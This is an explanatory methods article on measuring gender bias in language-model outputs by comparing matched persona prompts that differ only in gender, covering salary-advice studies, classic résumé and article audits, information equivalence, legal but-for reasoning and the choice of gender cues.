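# Varying only gender in language-model persona experiments: how to design the comparison and read the result

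## Comparing personas that differ only in gender: the idea and its origins

A gender-only persona experiment tests whether a large language model answers differently when the prompt describes a woman rather than a man. The researcher writes two prompts that are identical except for gender, sends both to the model and compares the answers. One prompt might read: "I am a woman applying for a job as a software engineer, with five years' experience. What starting salary should I request?" The other replaces "woman" with "man". Suppose the model recommends $115,000 to the woman and $120,000 to the man, and the difference persists when the researcher repeats the question. Gender is then the most likely explanation, because nothing else in the prompt changed.

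The description of the person is the *persona*. Here it is one sentence, but it can be as long as a full résumé. The *cue* is the wording that indicates the persona's gender, in this case "woman" or "man", and in other experiments a first name, a pronoun or a title. Two prompts that differ only in the gender cue form a *matched pair*. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, ask that the underlying request stay identical word for word, so that any difference in the answers can be attributed to the cue. When a persona has several traits, all of them except gender must also match within a pair. The prompts in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) open with a sentence giving the user's age, gender and nationality, with two options for each. Every request therefore has eight versions, which form four matched pairs for gender.

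Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran an experiment much like the salary example. In their first study, the persona was a marketing manager, a management consultant or a computer and information systems manager, aged 35 or 45, who stated a gender and asked for negotiation advice. Across 6,000 queries, the recommended salary averaged $2,408 more for men, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of job and age. A second study of 80,000 queries signaled gender through first names and pronouns instead, and tested four models. All four recommended higher salaries for men, but the size of the gap varied widely: Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. With gaps this different, the average across models depends heavily on how each model is weighted, and Born and her co-authors base their argument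 on the shared direction instead.

### Three positions for the persona

In the salary example, the persona is the user, the person typing the question. This is one of three positions a persona can take in a prompt.

| Position | One-line prompt, woman's version | What the answer reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Person judged | "I am hiring a software engineer. She has five years' experience. What starting salary should I offer?" | How the model values someone whom another person describes |
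| User | "I am a woman applying for a software engineering job. What starting salary should I request?" | How the model treats the person it is answering |
| Character played by the model | "You are a woman applying for a software engineering job. What starting salary do you request?" | How the model portrays a woman |

The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides persona research into role-playing, where the model takes on a persona, and personalization, where the model adapts to its user's persona. Fairness research draws a different distinction, between the people a model evaluates and the people who use it. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) argues for studying users because people may turn to chatbots more often to write their own résumés than to screen anyone else's. Abeliuk and colleagues add that a model could pass every test about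 the people it judges and still give women more hedged career advice when they ask for it.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether the gender gap depends on the speaker's position. The researchers asked four versions of ChatGPT for an opening salary offer for the same new graduate, once in the graduate's voice and once in the hiring manager's. When the graduate was asking, GPT-4 Turbo recommended on average $1,324 more with "he" pronouns than with "she" pronouns. When the manager was asking, the gap shrank to $132 and was no longer statistically significant. With GPT-4o, the graduate's version favoured men by $809, while the manager's version favoured women by $551, though the second figure missed the researchers' strict significance threshold. The comparison does not fully isolate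 the effect of position, because the graduate announces a set of pronouns whereas the manager simply uses one in a sentence. Still, testing only the manager's prompt on GPT-4 Turbo would have missed the gap in the graduate's.

Asking the model to play a character differs somewhat from the other positions, because no one receives the character's answer as advice. If a model playing a woman requests less than a model playing a man, it may be imitating, accurately or not, what it has read about how women negotiate. That matters a lot to a researcher who wants simulated survey respondents, but much less to a woman who wants advice. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) tested two of the positions in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. They first told models "You are a female" or "You are a male", or gave them an ethnicity or a migrant status, and set them multiple-choice exam questions. Of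 720 comparisons between personas, two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They then gave the persona to the user ("I am a…") and asked what salary to request, and 111 of 400 comparisons were significant. The change of position can't be assumed to explain the whole contrast, because the task changed too, and suggesting a salary leaves far more room for judgement than answering an exam question.

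### The basic quantity

The calculation is the same for every position. A *profile* is everything in the persona except gender, so a junior software engineer in Denver and a senior one in Boston are two different profiles. For each profile, we subtract the answer under the male cue from the answer under the female cue, then average the differences across profiles.

In symbols, let Yᵢ(F) be the model's answer for profile i with the female cue and Yᵢ(M) its answer with the male cue. The difference for that profile is

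Δᵢ = Yᵢ(F) − Yᵢ(M)

and the average over n profiles is

D = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n.

In an invented example with three profiles, the model recommends $98,000 to the junior woman and $100,000 to the junior man, $120,000 to both at the middle level, and $151,000 to the senior woman and $155,000 to the senior man. The differences are −$2,000, $0 and −$4,000, so their average, D, is −$2,000, meaning the model advises the woman to ask for $2,000 less on average. The individual differences are worth keeping because a D of zero can mean either that gender made no difference to any profile or that the model favoured women in some jobs and men in others by amounts that cancelled out.

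The sign is a convention that varies between papers. Born and her co-authors subtract the other way round, so their $2,408 would be −$2,408 here. The sign needs more care when the original profiles already have a gender. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a test of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, swaps the gender in each existing profile and subtracts the original answer from the swapped one. This gives female minus male for a man's profile, but male minus female for a woman's. Averaging these differences directly would make them offset each other and hide a real effect, so the analysis first flips signs where needed to make a positive number always mean a move towards the woman's side.

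### Why real records are not enough

Women and men who ask a chatbot about pay in real conversations would also differ in seniority, city, employer and phrasing, each of which can affect a salary. A researcher who simply collected these conversations and compared the recommendations could adjust for differences that the records contain, but not for those they leave out. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) describe this problem in labour surveys, where an employer sees more about a worker than the survey records, so two workers who look alike to the researcher may not look alike to the employer.

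Gaebler, Goel and colleagues met the same difficulty with a language model in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They had 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and an interview transcript, and asked GPT-3.5 to rate the applicants from 1 to 5. Women received the top rating more often than men, though the estimate was imprecise. The model might have been biased, or the women might have been better candidates, and the researchers could not tell which from the ratings alone. So they rewrote every application under eight identities, four racial groups by two genders, changing names, titles and pronouns but not the work history. Across eight models, the female versions scored moderately higher than the male versions of the same applications. Differences in qualifications could not explain this gap, because the male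 and female versions described the same career.

A matched pair of personas is meant to isolate the effect of gender by design, which statistical adjustment can do only in part. This works only to the extent that the cue changes what the model infers about gender and nothing else relevant, a condition called information equivalence.

### From Joan McKay to the fictitious résumé

The design is much older than language models. For *Are Women Prejudiced Against Women?* (1968), the psychologist Philip Goldberg took one article from each of six professional fields and cut it to about 1,500 words. He put the articles into two sets of booklets, so that an article signed John T. McKay in one set was signed Joan T. McKay in the other. Every booklet had three articles under men's names and three under women's. Forty women students each read one booklet and rated every article on nine questions, from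 1 (highly favourable) to 5 (highly unfavourable). The instructions never mentioned the writers' sex.

With six articles and nine questions, there were 54 comparisons between the male and the female name. The male name did better in 44 and the female name in seven, with three ties. People remember the 44, but it overstates the result somewhat, because the same readers' nine ratings of an article tend to rise and fall together, so they are not nine separate pieces of evidence. Field by field, the difference was statistically significant only in law, city planning and linguistics. Goldberg wrote that men came out ahead in every field, but in his table the art history article scored very slightly better under the woman's name. Applying the formula above to his six pairs of averages gives a D of about 2.5 points on the nine-question total, or a little over a quarter of a point per question, with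 higher meaning worse. The readers did rate the articles lower under Joan's name, but the difference was smaller than one might expect from "44 out of 54".

Others repeated the experiment many times. In *Goldberg Revisited*, Paludi and Bauer (1983) gave each of 360 students, half of them men, one article credited to John T., Joan T. or J. T. McKay. Men rated John's articles 1.9 on average and Joan's 3.0; women rated them 2.3 and 3.0. The initials were not gender-neutral in practice, because most readers, when asked afterwards, had assumed a sex for J. T., usually a man for the article on politics and a woman for the one on the psychology of women.

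Swim, Borgida and colleagues (1989), in *Joan McKay Versus John McKay*, pooled the studies that had used Goldberg's design and found that the average difference between ratings of men and women was negligible, even after allowing for the raters' sex and the year of publication. The results also varied too much for all the studies to be measuring one common effect, and Swim and colleagues could offer only possible explanations for the variation. Goldberg's result is therefore best read as one outcome of a sound method. A single set of articles and readers can show a clear gap that does not hold in general, and so can a single prompt and model.

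Economists and sociologists applied the idea to real employers. In early *audit studies* of hiring, they sent pairs of trained people, matched on age, height, dress and manner, to apply for the same jobs. Bertrand and Mullainathan list three problems with this method: coaching cannot make two people identical, the applicants knew the purpose of the study and could act accordingly, and the cost kept samples small. In a *correspondence audit*, the researcher instead sends out fictitious written applications under different names and counts the replies. British researchers were using this method to study the treatment of minorities by about 1970.

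The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, which was mainly about race. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning each a distinctively White or African-American name. Résumés with White names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with African-American names 6.45 percent, a relative difference of about 50 percent. In sales jobs, the only category where they used many names of both genders, women got slightly more callbacks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bertrand and Mullainathan noted that they had varied names and not race itself, and later work found that the names in such studies were often mismatched in other respects.

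### When the respondent is a model

A language model can respond to both versions of a profile, which is hard to arrange with a person. Goldberg could not give a student the same law article twice, signed John and then Joan, without revealing what he was testing, so he compared different readers. Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise sent each employer several different résumés and relied on random assignment to balance the differences between them. A model can answer the woman's prompt and the man's prompt in separate conversations, which gives a difference, Δᵢ, for every profile, provided that neither conversation affects the other. Some chatbots store a user's name and carry it into later chats, so a researcher has to switch such memory off or use an interface without it.

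Prompting is also cheap and fast. Geiger and colleagues sent 395,200 queries in about a day for $107.60, while Bertrand and Mullainathan needed most of a year for their 5,000 résumés. A researcher can therefore test hundreds of profiles instead of six articles. But samples of this size make very small gaps statistically significant. The $1,324 gap in GPT-4 Turbo was based on more than 12,000 answers per pronoun and had a p-value below one in a quadrillion, even though the median recommendation was the same for "he" and "she". At that scale, the size of the gap in dollars is more informative than the p-value.

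A model's answers vary between runs because most models choose their words partly at random. The same woman asking the same salary question may get $115,000 on one run and $120,000 on the next, so running one matched pair once proves very little. Sorokovikova and colleagues asked their salary question 30 times for each combination of persona, job level and field, and compared the two sets of answers. The *noise floor* is the amount by which answers differ when the identical prompt is run again, and a gender difference has to be clearly larger than this to count. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, rerunning unchanged prompts with 100 simulated respondents produced an average shift of about 0.09 standard deviations.

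## Deciding what counts as gender and what must stay the same

Before writing any prompt, a researcher has to choose which effect of gender to measure. The salary example offers three. The *effect of the whole cue* is the change in the recommended salary when "woman" replaces "man", for whatever reason. The *effect of believed gender* is the part of that change that arises because the model takes the applicant to be a woman, while everything else it infers about her stays the same. The *effect of gender with its social correlates* is the difference between the advice that women and men would get as they actually are, with the specialties, working hours and career histories that each group has on average. (A model's "belief" here means only what its answers treat as true or likely.)

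The effect to measure depends on the purpose of the study. A company that runs a chatbot may care most about the effect of the whole cue, because a user who mentions that she is a woman gets advice shaped by everything the model infers from that word. Someone looking for discrimination usually wants the effect of believed gender. An economist predicting how AI advice will change the pay gap also needs to include the social correlates, because the careers women describe to the chatbot will differ from those men describe. Swapping one word in a fixed sentence directly measures the effect of the whole cue. It measures the effect of believed gender only if information equivalence holds, and it misses the effect of the social correlates because the fixed sentence holds them constant.

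### Information equivalence

Information equivalence requires that the cue change no relevant belief except the one about gender. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, defined it for surveys that change one detail of an imaginary scenario. In their main test, they surveyed 3,080 Americans about a country about to build a nuclear bomb. They told some that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, then asked whether respondents would support using force against it. They also asked about ten other features of the country, including its region, wealth, religion and alliances.

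In the simplest version of the scenario, the label shifted the average answer on all ten features. Readers of the democracy version pictured a country that was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be an ally of the United States. If they were also less willing to attack it, the comparison alone could not show whether that was because it was a democracy or because they assumed it was an ally.

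Dafoe and colleagues explain the pattern with a "realistic Bayesian" reader, who knows which features go together in the real world and, on learning one, revises beliefs about the others. Their model predicts that a gender cue is likely to shift the same traits that would confound a comparison of real women and men. This prediction is a sensible starting point for language models too, because they learn from text in which gender goes together with occupation, hours and pay. It may be wrong in detail, because a reader who relies on stereotypes also violates information equivalence, but in a different pattern.

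In symbols, let Z be the cue, G the gender that the model infers, B its other inferences that matter to the answer, and Y the answer. A cue can reach the answer by two routes:

Z → G → Y

Z → B → Y

Information equivalence means that B is the same under both cues, which closes the lower route. It follows from a stronger assumption that economists call the *exclusion restriction*, under which Z affects Y only through G. Assigning the cue at random does not guarantee either assumption. Running each prompt a thousand times does not guarantee them either, because it averages out the noise but leaves the model's inferences in place.

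### Splitting the effect of a cue

Suppose the salary prompt doesn't say what kind of software the applicant writes, and one specialty pays $15,000 more than the rest. In this invented case, the model's answers reflect a 60 percent chance that the man works in the better-paid specialty and a 40 percent chance that the woman does. It recommends $120,000 for him and $115,000 for her.

Let Y(g, b) be the answer when the model infers gender g and background b, and let b with a subscript F or M be the background that the female or male cue suggests. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the difference D into two parts:

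D = [Y(F, b_F) − Y(M, b_F)] + [Y(M, b_F) − Y(M, b_M)]

The left bracket changes only the gender, and the right bracket only the background. The term that appears in both, Y(M, b_F), is the advice for a man whom the model believes to have the woman's chance of being in the better-paid specialty. That chance is 20 points lower than his own, which costs him 0.2 × $15,000 = $3,000, so the model would recommend $117,000. The split is then

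−$5,000 = (115,000 − 117,000) + (117,000 − 120,000) = −$2,000 − $3,000.

Only $2,000 of the gap comes from believed gender. Under information equivalence the right bracket would be zero and the whole $5,000 would. The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the female cue made the better-paid specialty more likely, by just enough to add $2,000, D would be zero and the researcher would miss a real penalty for being a woman. For this reason, Dafoe and colleagues warn that when information equivalence fails, the measured difference has no necessary relationship to the effect of the belief. (The sizes of the two parts can also depend on whose background the researcher holds fixed, if a specialty is worth more to one gender than to the other.)

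A researcher can't see the background inference but can remove it by naming the specialty in both prompts. If the gap falls from $5,000 to $2,000, then the specialty accounted for $3,000 of it. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) develops this idea of giving or withholding information about an intermediate factor. The gap that remains when both prompts include the information is the *controlled direct effect*. It still includes the effect of any inference the added detail leaves open, and the detail can prompt new inferences, for instance about the kind of employer that hires such specialists.

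Added details tend to hold constant what they mention and little else. Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study of attitudes to welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. Adding an assessment of the applicant's work made readers' beliefs about her depend less on her name, but the name still affected whether they thought she had grown up poor and would soon have another child.

A better remedy was to let chance decide the feature within the story. In another version of the nuclear scenario, an assassin shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The president either dies and the army takes over, or survives and the country remains a democracy. Readers who could see that luck had decided the outcome revised their other beliefs much less. People were still less willing to attack the democracy, by a slightly larger margin than before, so the original conclusion held in this case.

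A similar story is hard to write for gender. Chance determines a baby's sex, but the child then spends decades living as a girl or a boy, and someone who had lived as the other might never have applied for the job. The designer wants to change the applicant's gender at the time of the application and keep her career up to that point the same.

### Can the same person have another gender?

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a bundle of elements instead of a single unchangeable trait. A researcher can't reassign the bundle but can study its elements, and Sen and Wasow suggest two designs. One exposes people to a racial cue, such as a name on a résumé. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one element. For gender, the equivalent of the second design would be to compare the advice a model gives to women with and without a career break.

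Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that the elements can be separated so cleanly. They criticize the diagrams that researchers use to define fairness, in which "sex" is one box with arrows to its effects. A standard example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, because more women had applied to the departments that were harder to get into. Researchers usually draw one arrow from sex to choice of department and another directly from sex to admission, then hold the department fixed to isolate the direct effect.

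This analysis assumes *modularity*, meaning that a researcher can change one arrow in the diagram while everything else stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails here because the pattern of who studies what is part of what being a woman or a man means in a society. They call this relation *constitutive* rather than causal, and compare it with religion. Belief in the Pope's authority is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of being Catholic, so it makes little sense to ask for the effect of being Catholic without that belief.

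They support the claim with a thought experiment about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects everyone with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps cruel, but few people would call for a law against earlobe discrimination, because earlobes don't affect anyone's place in society. If a researcher could strip "woman" of all its social meaning, only a physical trait much like an earlobe would remain. Even a precise measurement of that trait's effect would not capture what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

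In the salary example, the objection applies to the phrase "five years' experience as a software engineer". Both prompts use the same words, but most software engineers are men, so the phrase describes a more typical case in the man's prompt than in the woman's. Holding the occupation fixed therefore matches the wording but may not match what it conveys.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that it is easy to tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who skips Mass and observe the decision, but they deny that the result isolates the effect of being Catholic from the effect of going to Mass. By the same argument, researchers who run a persona experiment can still report the difference they measure, but they cannot describe it as the effect of gender alone, separate from everything that gender involves.

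### Changing a signal instead of a person

One reply is that the experiment never changes anyone's gender. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) shifts the focus from a person's traits to other people's perception of them, which a researcher can alter. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) gives a related answer, that a résumé study changes a *signal* of race, setting it to what it would have been if the applicant had belonged to the other group.

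Weinberger illustrates the idea with forged paintings. A dealer can't turn a forgery into an original to find out whether buyers pay for authenticity, but can present an original as a forgery and see whether the offers fall. This test works even though only social convention makes a genuine painting worth more than a near-perfect copy. By the same reasoning, a researcher can test how a reader responds to signs of gender even if gender is as social as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say.

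The reply fits language models well. Weinberger thinks that résumé studies work because the employer learns about the applicant only from the résumé, and a model that receives a single prompt with no stored memory is in the same position. But the reply has drawbacks, most of which he acknowledges.

The experiment measures only how a reader responds to a gender signal in one setting. It holds the applicant's career fixed, so it doesn't measure how being a woman has already affected that career. In Weinberger's hiring example, past discrimination may have affected a candidate's qualifications. Leaving that effect out of the measurement assumes that an employer may fairly rely on qualifications, which is a moral assumption that the signal approach does not justify.

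The approach also needs a gender signal that the researcher can separate from the rest of the material. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the original's words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't rule out bias against Clinton as a woman, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, but once the director starts adjusting gestures, there is no obvious place to stop. A one-sentence salary question has few details that raise this problem, while a long chat may have many, including the user's own jokes and turns of phrase.

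Weinberger concedes that his account cannot separate race from class, and it likewise cannot separate gender from traits correlated with it. A cue treated as a signal of gender may also signal those traits, so the researcher still has to secure information equivalence by other means. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, raised a related concern that Sen and Wasow's approach seems to manipulate the conditions under which people encounter race rather than race or its elements.

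### The "but for" test in law

American courts have faced the same choice about what to hold fixed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" sex, and in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) the Supreme Court held that this protects employees fired for being gay or transgender. The majority applied the *but-for test*, under which sex is a cause of the firing if the firing would not have happened without it. The Court wrote that the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", which is also the method behind a matched pair of prompts.

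People can disagree about what it means to change only one thing. In *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022) describe such a disagreement between the Court's majority and Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented. Suppose a man loses his job because he is attracted to men. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, changing his sex but not the sex he is attracted to. She would have kept the job, so the majority concluded that sex was a cause. Alito held same-sex attraction fixed instead, so his comparison was a woman attracted to women. Because she would also have lost the job, he concluded that sex was not a cause. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann argue that neither the statute nor the idea of causation settles which comparison is right.

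When a persona prompt mentions a partner, changing the speaker's gender can also change whether the couple is same-sex. Consider "I am a man, and my husband and I are moving to Denver. What starting salary should I request?" Changing only "man" to "woman" makes the couple different-sex. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well keeps the couple same-sex but alters two words. Either comparison is defensible, but with the one-word swap, a gap in the suggested salaries could reflect how the model treats women or how it treats gay couples. Leaving the partner out avoids this ambiguity.

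Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann contrast the court's approach with the law on accidents. If a driver going 65 miles an hour in a 25 zone hits a child, whether the speed caused the injury depends on what the driver would have done instead. The law sets that alternative at 25, because that was the driver's duty. They think discrimination law likewise needs a view of how employers ought to treat people before anyone runs the test. For the salary experiment, this means first deciding which facts about an applicant may properly change the advice.

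The majority in *Bostock* gave a partial answer: sex need only be one cause among several, and it does not matter what the employer calls the rule. In an earlier case, an employer had required women to pay more into a pension fund because women live longer, and calling this an adjustment for life expectancy did not make it lawful. This answer helps against relabelling, but the result still depends on how the court describes the conduct it holds fixed. In *United States v. Skrmetti*, the Supreme Court (2025) considered a Tennessee law that bars minors from puberty blockers and hormones as treatment for gender dysphoria. The challengers held the drug fixed and pointed out that a boy could take testosterone to live as a boy while a girl could not. The majority held both the drug and the diagnosis fixed, and found that the law treated the sexes alike. SCOTUSblog reports that the majority concluded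 the but-for test was not met, and left open whether the test applies to the Equal Protection Clause.

Title VII also has a looser standard. *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*, in the National Law Review, explains that an employee can win a limited remedy, without damages or reinstatement, even if the employer would have made the same decision without the illegal motive. A matched pair can't detect that kind of influence, because both answers are the same.

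### Sorting a list of attributes

A designer can decide for each persona attribute whether to fix it, vary it or leave it out. To measure the effect of the whole cue, the designer includes only what users normally mention and words it identically in both prompts. Measuring the other two effects takes more thought. The table gives a reasonable choice for five attributes in the salary example.

| Attribute | To measure believed gender | To measure gender with its social correlates |
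|---|---|---|
| Experience | Fix, at several different levels | Vary as it does among real women and men |
| Career break | Fix within each pair, and test pairs with and without one | Vary at the real rate for each gender |
| Height | Leave out | Leave out, unless users mention it |
| Pregnancy | Leave out, and test separately among women | Include in women's prompts at the real rate |
| Hobby | Leave out, or fix within each pair and try several | Vary as it does in real messages |

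Experience is the easiest case because most people accept that it may affect pay. Stating five years in both prompts also prevents the model from inferring different amounts. Repeating the pair at two and ten years shows whether the gap changes with seniority.

A *career break* is harder to classify, because it is partly a consequence of gender. If a model lowers its recommendation by $6,000 for anyone who has had a break, every matched pair shows a difference of zero, and the model treats women and men equally by the standard of believed gender. But if 30 percent of women and 10 percent of men have had a break, the average recommendation is $1,200 lower for women (0.2 × $6,000). Whether that gap counts against the model depends on whether it should recommend less for people who spent time raising children, which no choice of prompt can settle. Testing pairs with and without a break does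 at least measure the $6,000 reduction.

Height is irrelevant to a salary question, and mentioning it may make the prompt look contrived. It also raises a simpler version of the difficulty in *Bostock*. A woman and a man may both be five feet ten, but she is tall for a woman and he is about average for a man. A designer who needs height for another task, such as advice on clothing or medicine, has to decide whether to match the inches or the relative height.

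*Pregnancy* has no ordinary counterpart in the man's prompt. "I am a pregnant man" can describe a transgender man, but it would change far more than the gender cue. Researchers can instead compare pregnant women with women who are not pregnant, which is Sen and Wasow's within-group design. They can also compare an expectant mother with an expectant father, but this tests how the model responds to new parents more than how it responds to pregnancy. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court found no sex discrimination in a California insurance programme that did not cover certain disabilities resulting from pregnancy. It reasoned that the programme divided people into "pregnant women and nonpregnant persons", and that there were women in both groups. A researcher who reasoned the same way would never count a penalty for pregnancy as a gender difference, even though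 it would fall almost entirely on women. Unlike pregnancy, having young children is common to men and women, so "I have two young children" can go into both prompts unchanged.

Many *hobbies* are gender cues. Knitting is stereotypically female, so if both personas in a pair knit, the experiment compares a conventional woman with an unconventional man. If both play football, the woman is the unconventional one. If the persona needs a hobby to sound like a real person, the designer can run the same pair with knitting, football and something less gendered, such as hiking. A gap that appears with only one hobby probably reflects how well that hobby fits each gender's stereotype.

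## Choosing how to tell the model a persona's gender

After deciding which attributes to hold fixed, a researcher has to choose the gender cue and where in the prompt to put it. The salary question can open with "I am a woman", come from a user named Emily, or follow an earlier conversation that a woman had with a chatbot. Researchers have often picked one cue and treated the result as the model's response to gender in general. Two large experiments from 2026 found that changing the cue can change the size of a gender gap and sometimes reverse it.

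### Three kinds of cue, three positions

An *explicit statement* gives the persona's gender directly, a *name* suggests it, and a *conversation history* reveals it only through what the person wrote earlier and how they wrote it. Each can go in the user's message, the system prompt or a memory line. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a company puts before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. A *memory line* is a note a chatbot has kept from the user's earlier conversations. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

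| Cue | User's message | System prompt | Memory line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | "I am a woman. What starting salary should I request?" | "The user is a woman." | "User is a woman." |
| Name | "My name is Emily. What starting salary should I request?" | "The user's name is Emily." | "User's name is Emily." |
| Conversation history | A woman's earlier messages, then the salary question | A transcript of an earlier chat with her | "User plays in a women's football league." |

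Stating the persona's gender explicitly isolates gender best, because the two prompts in a pair differ by only one word, and that word suggests less about age, class or ethnicity than a name does. But few people mention their gender before asking about pay. Doing so is customary in some places, such as the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people ask strangers to judge their conduct and many add a tag such as "(23F)" for a 23-year-old woman. Elsewhere it is unusual, and it can make the prompt look like a test. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may also take it as a request to tailor the answer. Both prompts in a pair state a gender, so these effects don't create a gap by themselves, but they may enlarge or suppress one.

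*Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) may show such a distortion. For the combined type of ADHD, 93.1 percent of responses were associated with women under explicit gender cues, compared with 60.7 percent under implicit cues. The clinical benchmark is 61.3 percent. One explanation proposed in the study, but not tested there, is that explicit cues activate training against bias, which then overcorrects.

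A name is a less clean cue because it also suggests age, class and ethnicity, but chatbots often have access to names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* reported in 2024 that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats, and that the most common single memory was a line giving the user's name. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who donated their ChatGPT data. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the entries without an explicit request, and had stored names for 63 percent of the participants. Each participant had at least 100 conversations, so the share is probably lower among occasional users. Names can also appear in material that users paste in, such as a résumé.

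Researchers can check which name a deployed chatbot has for a user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had participants type "What is my name?" into their own ChatGPT and report whether the name it gave would suggest a gender.

Conversation history is the most common of the three cues, since every message after the first has one, but it isolates gender least well. A woman's earlier messages differ from a man's in topic, length and tone, and any of these may affect the salary advice. Comparing a pair of histories therefore best approximates the effect of gender together with its social correlates. An explicit statement is the best cue for approximating the effect of the model's belief about the persona's gender.

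Researchers can vary writing style separately from the rest of a history. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two versions. The versions had either more or fewer hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), uses of "we" and adjectives such as "lovely", all of which linguists have found to be more common among women. Models answered the version with more of these features in plainer and less formal prose, most clearly for emails and job applications, while a woman's or man's name at the end of the request had virtually no effect. This is evidence about a style, which many men use and many women don't. In WildChat, a large collection of real chats, only about 5 percent of prompts contained a hedge and fewer than 1 percent a tag question, so the rewritten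 pairs probably exaggerate the contrast between real users.

The cleaner the cue, the less it resembles ordinary use. If all cues led to the same conclusion, a researcher could use the cleanest one.

### Do different cues lead to the same conclusion?

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts. They started with 501 questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether some treatment was illegal, and expanded them to 14,440 by varying details such as the job and the city. The right answer to each should not depend on the user's gender or race. They then added cues for Black and White women and men, using first names from three published lists, explicit descriptions, and chat histories from two collections of real conversations. A fourth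 cue, African American dialect, signalled only race. Names and descriptions appeared in a memory line before the question. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

They first tested whether different cues for the same group shift the answers in the same way. For each question, they subtracted the answer without a cue from the answer with one, then correlated these shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means that the shifts from two cues have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Their averages are for race, but they report similar patterns for gender. Lists of names correlated with one another at about 0.99, although most of the names were different. Names and explicit descriptions correlated at about 0.84, and chat histories correlated with the other cues at about 0.7.

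Part of this agreement arises because every shift for a question is calculated by subtracting the same no-cue answer, so random variation in that answer moves all the shifts together. The ranking of the correlations is therefore more informative than their levels. It implies that replacing one list of names with another is a weak check on a result, and that replacing a name with a description or a history is a much stronger one.

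The second test compared women with men. For each cue, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for women by the average for men, so that 1 means parity. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two cues fell on opposite sides of parity and their 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because each combination had six or seven cues, which form up to 21 pairs, and one reversing pair was enough. Non-overlapping intervals also show only that the two cues differ from each other, so one of the two gaps between women and men may still be indistinguishable from zero.

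Tonneau and colleagues also counted how often a study with a single cue would have disagreed with the conclusion that most cues supported. This count is more useful for planning a study. For gender, the disagreement occurred in 14 of 62 cases (22.6 percent), none of which involved names.

The gaps were small. In Llama's salary advice, the ratio of the woman's figure to the man's ranged from 0.976 to 1.007, depending on the cue. If the man is told to ask for $120,000, the woman is told to ask for between $2,880 less and $840 more. For GPT-5.2, the ratio ranged from 0.999 to 1.007, or from $120 less to $840 more.

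Tonneau and colleagues caution against treating these results as differences between women and men in general. Their gender comparisons come from prompts associated with Black and White users, and they chose names strongly associated with race. The women's names therefore include both Latoya and Bryleigh, and an apparent effect of gender may partly come from particular combinations of gender and race.

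### What the model infers from a cue

Different cues may produce different results because models barely detect some of them. Tonneau and colleagues tested this for race by showing the models the same prompts and asking them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown, guessing even from weak signals. Given an explicit description, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users more than 99 percent of the time, and OLMo did so 65 percent of the time. From names, Llama identified 5 to 11 percent and GPT-5.2 9 to 36 percent, depending on the list of names. From chat histories, no model identified more than 2 percent. English first names usually indicate gender more clearly than race, so the rates for gender would probably be higher, but this should be tested separately.

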